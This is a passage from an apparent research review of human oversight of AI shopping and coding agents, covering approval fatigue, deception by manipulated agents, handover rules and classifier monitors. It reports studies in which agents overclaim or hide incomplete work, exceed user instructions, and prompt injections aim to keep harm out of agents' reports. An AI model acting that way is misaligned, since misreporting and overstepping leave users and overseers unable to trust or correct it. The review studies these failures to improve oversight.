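Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, not a lasting preference. A product that learns from users' past decisions and treats every click as a preference could stop asking about actions that a tired user had stopped checking.

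To tell trust from fatigue, researchers could plant harmful requests at random among ordinary ones, with software that blocks the harmful action even if the user approves it. They would record how many planted requests people refuse and how many requests came before each one. If people skim harmless requests but keep catching the planted ones, their trust is probably selective and well placed. If they catch fewer as the day goes on, even though the agent is no more reliable than before, fatigue or habituation is more likely.

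Breaks, changes to the prompts' appearance and visible mistakes by the agent would also help distinguish fatigue, habituation and trust. A tired person should catch more after a rest, and a habituated person should catch more after the prompts change in appearance. Neither should make much difference to someone who simply trusts the agent, but a visible mistake should make that person more careful. People can also trust an agent too much without being tired, and they would then miss planted requests from the start.

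Hossain and colleagues planted bad requests, as did Yan, but in both studies each participant made at most 18 decisions in one short session. Bad requests made up half of all requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and 39% in Yan's, which gave people good reason to stay alert. A realistic test would have to make bad requests rare and run for weeks. In a shopping test, the bad requests would also have to involve misleading pages, such as a subscription form with a data-sharing box already ticked.

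Such a test would need many participants. If one request in 50 were planted, a person answering 20 requests a day would see fewer than three planted ones a week. A study of 100 people over four weeks would collect about 1,100 responses to planted requests, enough to compare the first week with the last.

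## When a manipulated agent misleads its overseer

Suppose an agent tells a user, "I ordered one pack of paper towels for $12," but the order is really a monthly subscription. The shop mentioned this only in small print, and the agent went by the large heading above it. Even a user who is alert, rested and good at spotting subscriptions has no reason to object if they read only the agent's message. The fourth condition for useful oversight is therefore that the agent's report is true, at least where the person relies on it instead of the page.

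Agent-mediated deception occurs when a manipulated agent misleads its user. The manipulation can come from a misleading page, as in this example, or from an attacker who wants the agent to do something harmful and leave that out of its report.

### A false message from a delegate the user chose

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank. A careful person can check the sender or ignore the message. Neither precaution helps against agent-mediated deception, because the report really does come from the agent the user chose, and the user is waiting for it after assigning the task. Most of the report may also be true, including the brand, the price and the delivery date.

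*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) separates strategic deception, such as misrepresenting one's intentions, from ordinary failures of reliability. In agent-mediated deception, the intention to deceive belongs to whoever manipulated the agent, not the agent itself. Training agents to be honest would solve only part of the problem, since an honest agent can still repeat a false claim it read on a page.

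The agent's report can also mislead by omission. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that leaving things out can change someone's decision even if every stated fact is true. For example, "Your subscription is active and the first month is free" may be accurate, but it doesn't tell the user that a data-sharing box was ticked.

### How reliable reports are without an attacker

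Agents often give misleading reports without being manipulated. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents running on 12 models to review sets of files and say what they had covered. The agents could have read every file, and the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had retrieved even one line found only in that file.

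The agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 622 of those runs (80%), the final report was misleading. The agents claimed a complete review in 409 of these reports and didn't disclose the gap in the other 213. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The false claims of a complete review hid real failures, since the agents that made them missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

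An AI model classified the reports, so some labels may be wrong, but the record of which files each agent opened came from its logs. A larger uncertainty is that the results may not apply to shopping. An agent reviewing dozens of files has many chances to skip work, whereas buying paper towels takes only a few steps and the user can see whether the parcel arrives.

Even an accurate report leaves out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 agent sessions and found that the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission was unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, but it means the agent selects the few facts its overseer sees.

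In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 (10.3%) of users' accounts of failed delegation involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. These accounts are complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work in general.

Attackers can also try to keep signs of an attack out of the agent's report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition, run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, in which attacks had to cause harm without leaving a sign in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models targeted, though the researchers call this an upper bound rather than a real-world rate.

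### What 303 people noticed

The main study of whether people notice agent-mediated deception came out in February 2026. The researchers built HAT-Lab, a platform where people do realistic work with agents manipulated in advance. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical field.

The study used nine scenarios, including writing cover letters, choosing a job applicant, preparing a medical report, answering emails and choosing a ride. Each participant did three, playing a role such as a project manager hiring someone. Each scenario included a manipulation with a specific effect. For example, the medical agent reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed, and the agent in the ride scenario overstated one service's fare by $10. In earlier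 tests with GPT-4o, the model that ran the agents, the manipulations worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly all participants should have received a manipulated result.

The researchers gave each participant one of three kinds of warning. For each scenario, they asked whether the participant had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as suspicion.

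| Warning | How it appeared | Group size in the text | Group size in the results | Suspicion reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | A notice at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | An icon and a short warning with every response | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog that stopped the work when the output was suspicious | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Participants who said "Yes" or "Unsure" also had to describe what seemed wrong. With the one-time disclaimer, only 2.7% identified the attack correctly. With the interrupting alert, the figure appears to be 17.2%, although the researchers call both numbers perception rates in one passage.

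Even when an alert stopped their work, participants reported no suspicion three quarters of the time. Some may have dismissed the alert without reading it, and others may have read it, looked at the agent's answer and found nothing wrong.

### What the percentages measure

The researchers describe random assignment to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results fit groups of 183, 60 and 60 better. With the interrupting alert, four of the scenarios had suspicion rates of 40%, 50%, 15% and 15%, which are exactly 8, 10, 3 and 3 people out of 20. A group of 60 would have had 20 people in each scenario. The overall suspicion rate of 14.1% also matches the uneven groups. If the groups were that uneven, participants were not assigned as described, and the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

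The percentages are probably also shares of tasks, although the researchers present them as shares of participants. Elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. That is far too many if the rates in the table refer to participants, but plausible if each participant had three chances to notice something.

With either set of group sizes, the gap between the disclaimer and the alert is hard to attribute to chance. The gap between the reminder (20%) and the alert (25%) could well be chance. The study therefore gives some reason to think a one-time disclaimer is the weakest of the three warnings, but little reason to prefer interrupting alerts to constant reminders.

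Counting "Unsure" as suspicion makes participants look more perceptive than they were. Some may also have answered "Yes" simply because they had just seen an alert saying that something was suspicious. Every scenario contained a manipulation, so we can't tell how often participants would have suspected an agent that was working properly. The study also had no group without a warning.

These rates measure whether participants noticed the manipulation, not whether they avoided it. The researchers write that over 92% of attacks in the medical scenario got through because only 7.3% of participants perceived them. But people can reject an agent's recommendation without suspecting manipulation, as they did when they watched Operator. A participant might, for example, prefer another job applicant for other reasons. The share of participants who avoided the attack could therefore be higher than the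 share who suspected it, or lower if some felt uneasy but accepted the result anyway.

The researchers gave participants tasks to finish and told them to approach the tasks naturally, but didn't assign them to oversee anything. Someone whose only job was to check the agent's output would probably notice more. But people who use a shopping agent at home are usually trying to get their shopping done, so in this respect the study may be closer to everyday use than a test of dedicated overseers would be.

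Participants may have had more help than ordinary users. The published questionnaire for the cover letter scenario ends by disclosing the manipulation and asking how severe the problem is. If participants answered questions like this between tasks, they began the second and third tasks knowing that these agents could mislead them.

The same question also weakens the researchers' conclusion that people know when a task is risky but don't act on it. Participants gave the medical scenario the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5. If the questionnaire had just described the manipulation to them, that rating doesn't show that they knew about the risk while they were working.

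### Did experts do worse?

The researchers also conclude that experts are more vulnerable, because people with technical expertise reported suspicion less often than others in all three groups. With the one-time disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for others. If these are shares of people, they represent about 5 of 69 experts and 11 of 114 others, and two more suspicious experts would have reversed the order. If they are shares of tasks, the counts are larger, but the difference could still easily be due to chance.

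Experts and others also did different mixes of tasks, because some scenarios required relevant experience, so it is fairer to compare them on the two coding scenarios that both groups did. Experts reported suspicion 0% and 9.1% of the time on these, and others 8.1% and 13.5%. These rates would fit groups of 22 experts and 37 others. If so, each gap would have closed if one or two more experts had reported suspicion.

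The evidence on education is better. People with a master's degree or doctorate reported suspicion 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. If education made no difference, the chance of so large a gap would be well under 1%, according to the researchers' test. But a postgraduate degree in another subject isn't expertise in the task. The safest reading is that expertise didn't protect people in this study, which is still worrying for anyone who hopes skilled users will catch what others miss.

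### How people came to accept the result

The researchers sorted participants' explanations into six patterns. Some participants were absorbed in the task, like an IT professional who missed the risk alerts because they were focused on solving problems. Some checked the first few results and trusted the rest. Others accepted the risk because the agent was so useful, assumed that an agent that works well must also be safe, or became less careful after good experiences. Still others took warnings as a sign that the system was well designed.

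Checking only some of an agent's results is a particular problem when the agent has been manipulated. If an agent makes random mistakes, checking five results out of 20 gives a rough idea of how good the others are. But a manipulated agent may be wrong about only one thing, such as the fare of a single ride service, so all five checked results can be correct even though one of the other 15 is wrong.

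The researchers argue that these patterns reinforce each other, starting with usefulness and ending with people handing over their judgement. They support this sequence with quotations, but they did not follow individuals through it. Participants also spent only about 40 minutes in the study, a short time to observe trust growing.

People who found the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected reported suspicion 24.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for everyone else. The researchers take this as evidence for a sceptical mindset. But participants rated consistency after the task, so those who had already noticed something odd would have given a low rating. Knowing what a correct answer should look like probably also helps people notice problems, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of suspicion on the ratings.

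### Warnings that raised trust

Participants who missed the manipulation despite reminders or alerts often said they trusted AI systems more after the study. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who see a warning system working may assume it will catch anything serious.

In the group with interrupting alerts, people who missed the manipulation rated the experience as more pleasant than people who noticed it (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5). The researchers took the high ratings as a sign that users value the interruption. But the higher ratings came from the people the alerts had failed to help, so a company that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could keep ones that don't work.

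Other evidence that warnings raise trust is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people about short passages of advice, some with disclaimers. A few described disclaimers about AI as a sign of honesty, and one said a disclaimer increased their confidence. But the placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much influence people said it had. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one, so the ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do.

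HAT-Lab's alerts were also much more useful in some scenarios than in others. Compared with the one-time disclaimer, they raised suspicion from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for choosing a ride and from 9.3% to 15% for emails. These figures are rough, with about 20 people in each scenario, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: participants can reread a cover letter in a minute, while they have to look up a quoted fare elsewhere to check it.

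The ride scenario is the closest of the nine to online shopping. An alert can warn the user to be careful with a price comparison, but it doesn't show them the real price. If they check the agent's comparison again, they will see the same wrong price.

### Why this weakness belongs to the pair

A misleading page can deceive a person shopping alone or an agent working alone. Agent-mediated deception involves both, because the person judges the page through the agent's account. Any error the agent misses can then reach the person as a finished conclusion, without the small print or odd layout that might have made them suspicious.

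The agent may also persuade its overseer more effectively than the page would. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (Danry et al., MIT Media Lab, 2025) reports that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more AI answers to be correct, including wrong ones, when they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Explanations that gave points for and against an answer led to the least false trust. Asking an agent to justify a purchase could therefore make an overseer more likely to approve a bad one.

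The overseer can also influence the agent. When the person approves a step, their answer becomes an instruction from the user, whom the agent is supposed to follow. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Invisible Ink Threats* that asking non-expert users for confirmation can make a manipulated agent more likely to go ahead, though an AI model played nearly all of the users.

Suppose manipulation leads an agent to consider 100 harmful steps. Working alone, it would carry out 60 and drop the other 40 because something about them seemed doubtful. Suppose it instead asks the user about all 100, and the user, relying on the agent's descriptions, approves 75. The user has stopped 25 steps, but 15 more go ahead than if the agent had worked alone. Confirmation reduces harm here only if the user approves fewer than 60.

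The earlier failure-rate formula misses this effect because it treats the agent's own failure rate f as fixed. Here, a "yes" can cause a failure that would not have happened without an overseer.

The user and the agent can also each treat the other as the safeguard. The user approves a step because the agent read the page and recommended it, and the agent proceeds because the user approved. This looks like two checks, but both depend on the agent's reading of the page, so the user's approval doesn't protect against a mistake in that reading.

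### What independent evidence restores

The overseer can avoid this circularity by looking at something the agent didn't write, such as the checkout page in the paper towel example, where "renews monthly" appears under the price. The person's judgement then doesn't depend on whether the agent noticed those words or chose to mention them.

Evidence is independent only if whatever misled the agent can't also change the evidence. A second message from the agent confirming that the order is correct doesn't qualify. A screenshot the agent selected is better, but the agent may have left out the part that matters. Stronger evidence includes the live page, a record of clicks kept by separate software, an email from the shop and an approval screen the agent can't alter.

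An experiment with agents suggests that the timing of the evidence also matters. *SEAM* (2026) stopped computer-operating agents just before they confirmed an action and asked them whether to submit it. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 17 to 27 points when the key fact was on the page in view. It made almost no difference when the agent had read the fact in an email several steps earlier. Human overseers may behave differently, but they too would more easily catch a renewal notice beside the approval button than one they had to remember from an earlier page.

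Agents can also provide better evidence by changing how they write their reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a report state what the agent's actions establish as well as what the agent did. In one case, an agent tested a plug-in using a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. The test couldn't establish that, and the user's next attempt hung.

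A shopping agent following this advice would report the checkout total and the page where it appeared instead of "no extra charges", so the user could check the total against the live page.

Giving overseers more evidence doesn't guarantee that they will check an agent's work better. In three user studies of people reviewing a computer-operating agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long record of the agent's steps. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It also made them more confident, so a record that is easier to read can increase overseers' trust without helping them catch more errors.

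Overseers who open the page are protected against a false report, but the page can still mislead them directly. If they do as well as the participants in Guo and colleagues' tests, they will catch about 18% of hidden details such as late fees. They would catch none by reading only a report that omits those details.

Users can detect some false reports only with evidence from outside the page. If an agent overstates the price of a competing ride, the booking page for the ride it recommends can still be accurate in every detail. The user would have to check the price on the competitor's own website or app before approving the booking.

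## Adjustable autonomy: when control should pass to the person

A user who checked every step on the live page would be well protected against false reports but would do most of the shopping themselves. Skipping the checks would save that time, but the user would then accept whatever the agent accepted. Most people will want something in between, so someone or something has to decide which steps the user should check.

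Under adjustable autonomy, how much an agent may do without asking depends on the situation. A handover passes control over a decision from the agent to the person, or back. For example, an agent might buy the usual $12 paper towels from a shop the user knows, but hand the decision to the user when an unfamiliar shop charges $60 or a subscription appears at checkout.

### Levels of automation and mixed initiative

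In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the system suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it ignores the person. A system can use different levels for different parts of a task, so a shopping agent might search at a high level and pay at level 5.

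A level of autonomy describes how a person and a system share control at one moment. An agent that asks for approval before every click has a fixed level, and so does one that never asks. Adjustable autonomy adds a rule for moving between levels as the situation changes.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the agent can start the handover. Horvitz described the idea in 1999 with LookOut, and *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites LookOut as an early assistant that found scheduling tasks in a user's email. LookOut weighed the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing, given how likely it was that the user wanted help.

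An agent can have adjustable autonomy without mixed initiative, for example if it decides when to ask the user and the user can't interrupt it. In a watch mode where the user can pause the agent but the agent never asks, only the user has the initiative.

Tang and colleagues recommend mixed-initiative handover for misleading websites, meaning that either the person or the agent can start the handover. They argue that people who watched Operator reacted too late to start every handover themselves, while an agent that kept asking would tire its user. Their study tested only one arrangement, so it shows problems with watching but not whether mixed initiative would solve them.

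### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the agent's next step would complete a manipulation, and L the user's loss if it does. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user catches a share c of the manipulations (the catch rate), so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − c). The user also pays k, the cost of dealing with the question. Asking saves p × L × c and costs k, so the agent should ask when:

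p × L × c > k

If a question takes the user 20 seconds and their time is worth $30 an hour, each question costs about $0.17. The table applies the rule to some invented cases.

| Situation | p | L | c | Saving from asking | Worth $0.17? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchase, alert user | 2% | $50 | 50% | $0.50 | Yes |
| Unwanted purchase, tired user | 2% | $50 | 10% | $0.10 | No |
| Small overcharge, alert user | 2% | $5 | 50% | $0.05 | No |
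| Unwanted purchase at a more honest shop | 0.5% | $50 | 50% | $0.13 | No |
| Annual subscription at a more honest shop | 0.5% | $200 | 50% | $0.50 | Yes |

In the second row, approval fatigue lowers the catch rate to 10%, so the agent should stop asking under the rule, even though the manipulation is as likely and as expensive as before. It might be better to block the step or leave the basket unpaid until the user has rested, but the formula compares only asking with going ahead.

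A question probably costs more than $0.17. If the user needs another 30 seconds to get back to what they were doing, the cost rises to $0.42. Users also refuse some harmless steps. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused about 6% of the actions the task required. If each of these refusals costs $5 in lost time or a missed purchase, that adds about $0.29 to the average cost of a question, and asking no longer saves more than it costs, even in the first row.

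A loss of privacy is also harder to price than an unwanted purchase. Few users could put a dollar figure on having their address passed to an advertiser, and an agent that sets L to zero for anything without a price would never ask them about privacy.

### Why successful manipulation doesn't trigger a question

To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate p. But a dark pattern often works on an agent because it notices nothing wrong, so the agent's estimate of p is too low in the cases where the user most needs to be asked.

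Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 20 of which involve a manipulation. It recognises 12 of these and avoids them without help. The other eight look like ordinary steps, and the agent estimates a 0.1% chance of manipulation at each remaining step. If a successful manipulation loses $50 and the person would catch half of those they were asked about, asking appears to save only $0.025 per step on average. The agent therefore never asks, and all eight manipulations succeed.

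The true rate of manipulation among the remaining 988 steps is about 0.8%, which makes each question worth $0.20. Asking about all of them would cost about $165 of the user's time and prevent four manipulations, worth $200 in total. The gain is small and would disappear if the user's attention faded over that many questions.

Now suppose that all eight manipulations fall among 100 steps that involve paying, subscribing or sharing data. Asking the person about only those steps would cost $17 and still prevent $200 of losses. This works even if the agent doesn't detect the manipulation, because the rule depends on the type of step. This is the best argument for fixed rules about payments and personal data alongside the agent's judgement.

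The agent can also misjudge the loss. If a page shows a price of $12 but hides that the charge recurs every month, the agent will estimate the loss at $12 when the user stands to lose $144 in a year.

### What people want to decide themselves

People who watched Operator wanted to delegate searching, changing settings and filling in forms. They wanted to make consequential decisions themselves, especially about money, and to have a say when several options were reasonable. One participant told Tang and colleagues that an agent would probably be better than they were at finding things in settings. Another didn't want its help with shopping at all, "Because it's my money." A third wanted to see the top three choices and pick one.

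This division of work doesn't match where agents fail. Operator avoided the dark pattern in every task that involved choosing a product, the decision people most wanted to keep. People were happy to hand over filling in forms, but websites put pre-ticked consent boxes in forms, and several agents in the same study left one ticked.

It still makes sense for the user to choose the product, because they know their own taste and budget. But handing the agent the whole form delegates too much. The agent could fill in the name and address and let the user decide on any box that shares data. People often leave these boxes ticked too, so this would help only if the agent's request made the box hard to miss.

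In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had 12 people try a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web and ask its user for approval. Participants wanted to approve steps such as paying, sending emails and subscribing. Half thought they did not need to approve adding an item to a basket. Dropping that request would do little to help a shop that slips in an extra item, because the shop adds the item itself, without any action by the agent that would trigger a request.

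People seem to scrutinise large decisions more than small ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. Users may reject a plan just because they want something different, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they catch more harmful plans. Participants who tried Magentic-UI also often edited its plans, usually to add personal preferences.

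### Relying on the person to step in

When only the user can start a handover, they need to know there is something to decide. Peng and colleagues gave four blind or low-vision people an agent to use on everyday websites for a week. It reported finishing 484 tasks but had finished only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the user's instruction had left a choice open and the agent had made that choice without asking. For example, it picked one of several equally cheap flavours of sparkling water.

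In later interviews, participants said that in 95% of such cases they hadn't realised there were other options. The interviews covered only about three of these tasks per person, so the exact figure means little. People watching Operator also missed alternatives, even though sighted users can see more of the page.

Even a user who notices a problem may let it pass. One participant in the Magentic-UI study saw the agent looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

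Data from Claude Code suggest that people rely more on stepping in as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports a figure of over 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions, and says that interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic cautions that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing the default settings to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier).

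The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while someone using automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. This habit helps little against dark patterns, because an agent that falls for one may behave normally.

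### Leaving it to the agent to ask

Peng and colleagues built Morae to pause when a user's preference is unclear. Before each step, Morae checks, for example, whether several products fit the instruction or whether the instruction leaves out something the website needs. If it finds an ambiguity but has too little information about the options, it looks at more of the page. Once it has enough, it pauses and shows the user the choices.

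They tested it on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, and ran each task three times.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the task needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when it needed no pause | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of needed pauses the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Morae was better than the other agent at asking when it should, but worse at finishing tasks that needed no question, so their overall results were almost equal. About 40% of Morae's pauses came too early or were unnecessary, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made.

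Ten blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and a simpler agent. With Morae, they made more choices that matched their preferences than with Operator (4.03 versus 2.98 on average) and completed more tasks (5.5 versus 3.9), but they took longer (129 seconds versus 87). At $30 an hour, the extra time would cost about $0.36, which may be worth it to get the right product. Better pauses don't explain all of the benefit, because Morae also gave spoken and audio feedback, while Operator streamed pictures of a remote screen that participants' screen readers couldn't read.

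Peng and colleagues tested unclear preferences, not manipulation, though the two can overlap. Of the 182 ambiguous tasks in their first study, 107 involved instructions that left out a detail, so the agent left fields empty or at their default settings. An agent that lists such defaults for the user might also list a pre-ticked data-sharing box. But manipulation can also remove the ambiguity that would have caused the agent to ask. If two packs of staples cost the same and one has a false "only 2 left" label, the agent may choose that pack because of the label, without pausing to ask the user.

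Magentic-UI asks for help less readily. Its instructions allow a question during a task if the task needs clarifying or if the software is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on 162 research questions with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had a written method for solving each question, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

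The questions can't account for all of that improvement, because the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The policy suits an agent that can detect when it is in difficulty, but an agent that has accepted a hidden subscription without detecting it won't ask for help.

### Rules by type of action

Magentic-UI also has a guard that can require the user's approval even when the agent isn't stuck. The developer marks every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a separate language model determines whether each click needs approval.

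This combination covers more than fixed rules alone, but the middle group brings back the problem of estimating p. Here, another language model has to recognise that the button marked "Continue" also starts a subscription.

Unlike Peng and colleagues, Mozannar and colleagues built adversarial scenarios for their system, 24 in all. The scenarios included requests to read private keys, a fake browser update and prompt injection, none of which reveals much about ordinary dark patterns.

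Users can also write the rules. In Yan's study, a third group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the other two groups.

These people blocked 97 of the 245 actions that went beyond the user's request (39.6%). People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6%. After adjusting for the mix of actions and their order, Yan estimates the difference at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

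Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People with rules approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action, and it is less clear why. Some of the gap could arise because cautious people had set "never" and so received no request, but that can't explain all of it. For a $25 airport lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who received the request approved it. Even if the four who received no request would all have refused, 54% of the group would have bought the pass, compared with 32% of those who had to approve every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already been careful.

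Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment had ended, which could also have made the groups different. But the gap was slightly larger among the people recruited first, though only 16 of them had written rules.

The rules saved little effort. They reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but total time, including the time spent setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving would grow over a longer period because people set the rules once.

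A "never" rule works even when the user isn't paying attention. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions, but also 11 that the task required. For reading private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked the two excessive actions without blocking anything useful. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and a blanket ban on reading private information would make an everyday assistant much less useful.

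Software developers often give agents too much freedom. Anthropic says that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover programs that can run any code, so the rules allow far more than they seem to.

Yan's agent exceeded its instructions without encountering a misleading page, so this study didn't test manipulation either. A rule about subscriptions could help against a hidden subscription only if the software recognised that a click would start one.

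### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode. In this mode, according to Anthropic, a second model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden on a web page don't reach the classifier.

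The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen at least 50 requests.

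At these catch rates, many questions would fail the asking rule. If the user has a 2% chance of losing $50, a catch rate of 13.6% makes a question worth $0.14, slightly less than the value of 20 seconds of the user's time. The same catch rate might still justify asking a developer who could lose a company's data.

A person who reviewed only the commands auto mode had allowed would add even less. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is another case of shared weaknesses, since most of the commands the classifier missed also got past people.

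These results come from the company that sells the product. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than developers working on their own projects. The gap is so large that this may not change which did better, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in real work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against one form of manipulation, prompt injection, using 72 scenarios tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and it notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of that mode. Yan describes Codex as combining approval modes with fixed policies and a sandbox, which limits what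 the agent's commands can reach.

None of these tests included dark patterns, against which the design that works for prompt injection could be a drawback. For example, a user might ask an agent to subscribe to a creator on a page where a data-sharing box is already ticked. A reviewer that sees only the instruction and a click on "Subscribe" would find that they match. It would have to read the page to spot the box, and then the page could mislead it too.

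Auto mode returns control to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That rule is sensible for an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but a dark pattern that the classifier had accepted would not trigger it, because no actions would be blocked.

### When nobody answers

A handover also fails if the person is in a meeting or asleep. In 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem with software assistants that managed researchers' meetings. An assistant that waited indefinitely for its user could leave everyone else waiting in the meeting room, while one that decided too soon could make a serious mistake. They proposed planning a sequence of moves in advance, in which the assistant could ask the user, wait for a while, postpone the meeting to give the user more time to reply, ask again, and decide for itself only when further delay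 would do too much harm.

A shopping agent can often delay the decision at lower cost by leaving the item in the basket, but some websites try to make waiting look expensive. Suppose the agent has asked about a $12 purchase, the user hasn't replied, and the price will supposedly rise to $15 when a timer runs out in four minutes. In the first example in the table, asking was worth $0.33 after subtracting the cost of the user's time. Buying without an answer gives up that $0.33 to avoid a possible $3 increase. Waiting is therefore better if there is less than about an 11% chance that the timer is genuine, assuming the user eventually replies.

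An agent that believes every countdown timer would buy immediately, so a false deadline could remove the user from the decision without deceiving the user.

Software can also treat silence as consent. Yan suggests that an agent could show a short countdown before a reversible action and go ahead unless the user cancels, much like level 6 on the scale of automation. This saves effort when the user is at the screen but amounts to automatic approval when they have left the room, so it is a poor choice for payments or sharing personal data, which the user can't take back.

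## What a request for approval should show

Suppose an agent fills in a form to subscribe its user to a creator's newsletter, then stops to ask, "Subscribe to this creator? Yes/No". The form has a pre-ticked box that lets the creator share the user's email address with advertisers. The agent has asked at the right moment but hasn't mentioned the box, so a user who wants the newsletter will press "Yes" and share their email address without having decided to.

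### Rebuilding the request

The first change is to describe what the click will do. A user who wants to subscribe may not know that the same click will let the creator share their email address. Stating this in the request helps an overseer who followed the agent's cursor and missed the box, as happens in attentional tunneling.

The request should also show what the agent has and hasn't read. Tang and colleagues found that people watching Operator often couldn't tell whether it had checked for hidden fees, privacy terms or other options, and wanted to know. A line such as "The agent has not opened the privacy policy" would spare users some of the guessing that added to participants' cognitive load. This line should come from the browser's log, because agents often overstate what they have covered. The log is most useful for showing what the agent skipped, since an agent can open a page of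 terms and still miss an important clause.

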